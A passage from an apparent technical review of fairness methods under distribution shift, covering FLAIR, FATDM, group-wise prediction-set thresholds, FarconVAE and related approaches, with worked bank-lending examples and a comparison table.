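FLAIR narrowed the gap in every domain, but the remaining gap ranged from 2 to 28 points. This is expected because FLAIR balances the groups in its training domains, and that balance doesn't carry over to a domain where the difference between the groups' base rates is larger or smaller than in training.

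The stated correlations can't be values of c. A model that classifies 98.3% of the images correctly reproduces the base rates almost exactly, so its gap of 0.35 in the "0.1" domain implies that c was about 0.35 there. The experiment therefore doesn't show how FLAIR's performance varies with c.

FLAIR's loss of accuracy is plausible, because when groups are of equal size, a nearly perfect model must lose at least half a point of accuracy for every point by which it narrows the gap. FLAIR narrowed the gap by 6.4 points on average and lost 4.7 points of accuracy, somewhat more than the minimum of 3.2. FATDM did almost as well, with an average gap of .165 and an accuracy of 91.8%, which suggests that FLAIR's handling of correlation shift added little here.

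Li and colleagues also used records of New York police stops, with boroughs as domains, gender as the group and frisking as the outcome. The average gap fell from .113 to .073, and accuracy fell from 62.6% to 60.7%.

### Separate thresholds for prediction sets

Some guarantees still hold when c, the correlation between group and outcome, changes, because they apply within each combination of group and outcome, as equalized odds does. A recent example uses prediction sets, which list the possible outcomes for a case and should include the true one at a stated rate, called coverage. To build sets with 90% coverage, one scores how badly each possible outcome fits a case and finds the threshold that 90% of true outcomes in a calibration sample score below. The set for a new case then includes every outcome that scores below the threshold.

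In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) compared a single threshold with separate ones for each combination of label and attribute. One task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds, with the background (water or land) as the attribute. With a single threshold, one model's prediction sets contained the right label for 89% of all images but only 51% of waterbirds on land. Separate thresholds raised the 51% to 85% without retraining the model.

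Octadion and colleagues calibrated on images whose attribute matched the label 95% of the time, then lowered the match in the test data to 50%. Because the labels were balanced, the correlation c fell from 0.9 to zero, a larger drop than in any of the fairness experiments. Coverage of the worst group changed by at most 2.4 points with separate thresholds and at most 3.7 points with a single threshold, so separate thresholds improved the level of coverage but hardly its stability. Coverage was stable with both methods because the test changed only how many images had each combination of attribute and label. They didn't test changes within a combination, such as a fall in income among people who still repay.

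Equal coverage also doesn't guarantee equal acceptance rates. Suppose a bank approves everyone whose set contains only "repay". Even if coverage is 90% for every combination, the share of each group it approves still depends on the group's base rate, so the approval gap changes with c. Applicants whose set contains both outcomes get no decision. Separate thresholds made such sets more common in the waterbird example, raising the average number of labels per set from 0.98 to 1.21.

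### What each approach needs

The survey *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* lists five methods that address a change in c. Two, including resampling, need data from the new population, and two others, including FEDORA, need several training domains. The fifth, FarconVAE, needs neither. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, FarconVAE raised the parity score on faces from .51 to .66 but lowered accuracy by 4.6 points. It barely changed the parity score on photos or police stops.

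| Approach | What it must know | What it protects | What it gives up when a good estimate of c exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling to a range | A range that contains the true c | Parity, partly; rarely worse than the baseline | A correction short by half the width of a centred range |
| Shifty | The new distribution, to test the candidates | Whichever definition of fairness the test uses | The better models that training on corrected data can produce |
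| FEDORA and FLAIR | Several domains, with content that stays the same in new ones | Parity in unseen domains, incompletely | The estimate itself, which they can't use |
| Separate thresholds for prediction sets | Labelled calibration data for every combination of group and outcome | Coverage, if each combination stays the same inside | Equal approval rates, which they don't pursue |

A bank with records from several years can also use them to set a range. Suppose c was 0.36 in the training data and 0.31 and 0.25 in the two years since. Setting the upper end at 0.25 assumes only that c hasn't risen since. If the true value is now 0.216, the bank gets a gap of about 2 points without waiting for new applicants to repay or default. If c has gone back up to 0.34, using the same range raises the gap from about 1 point to 6.
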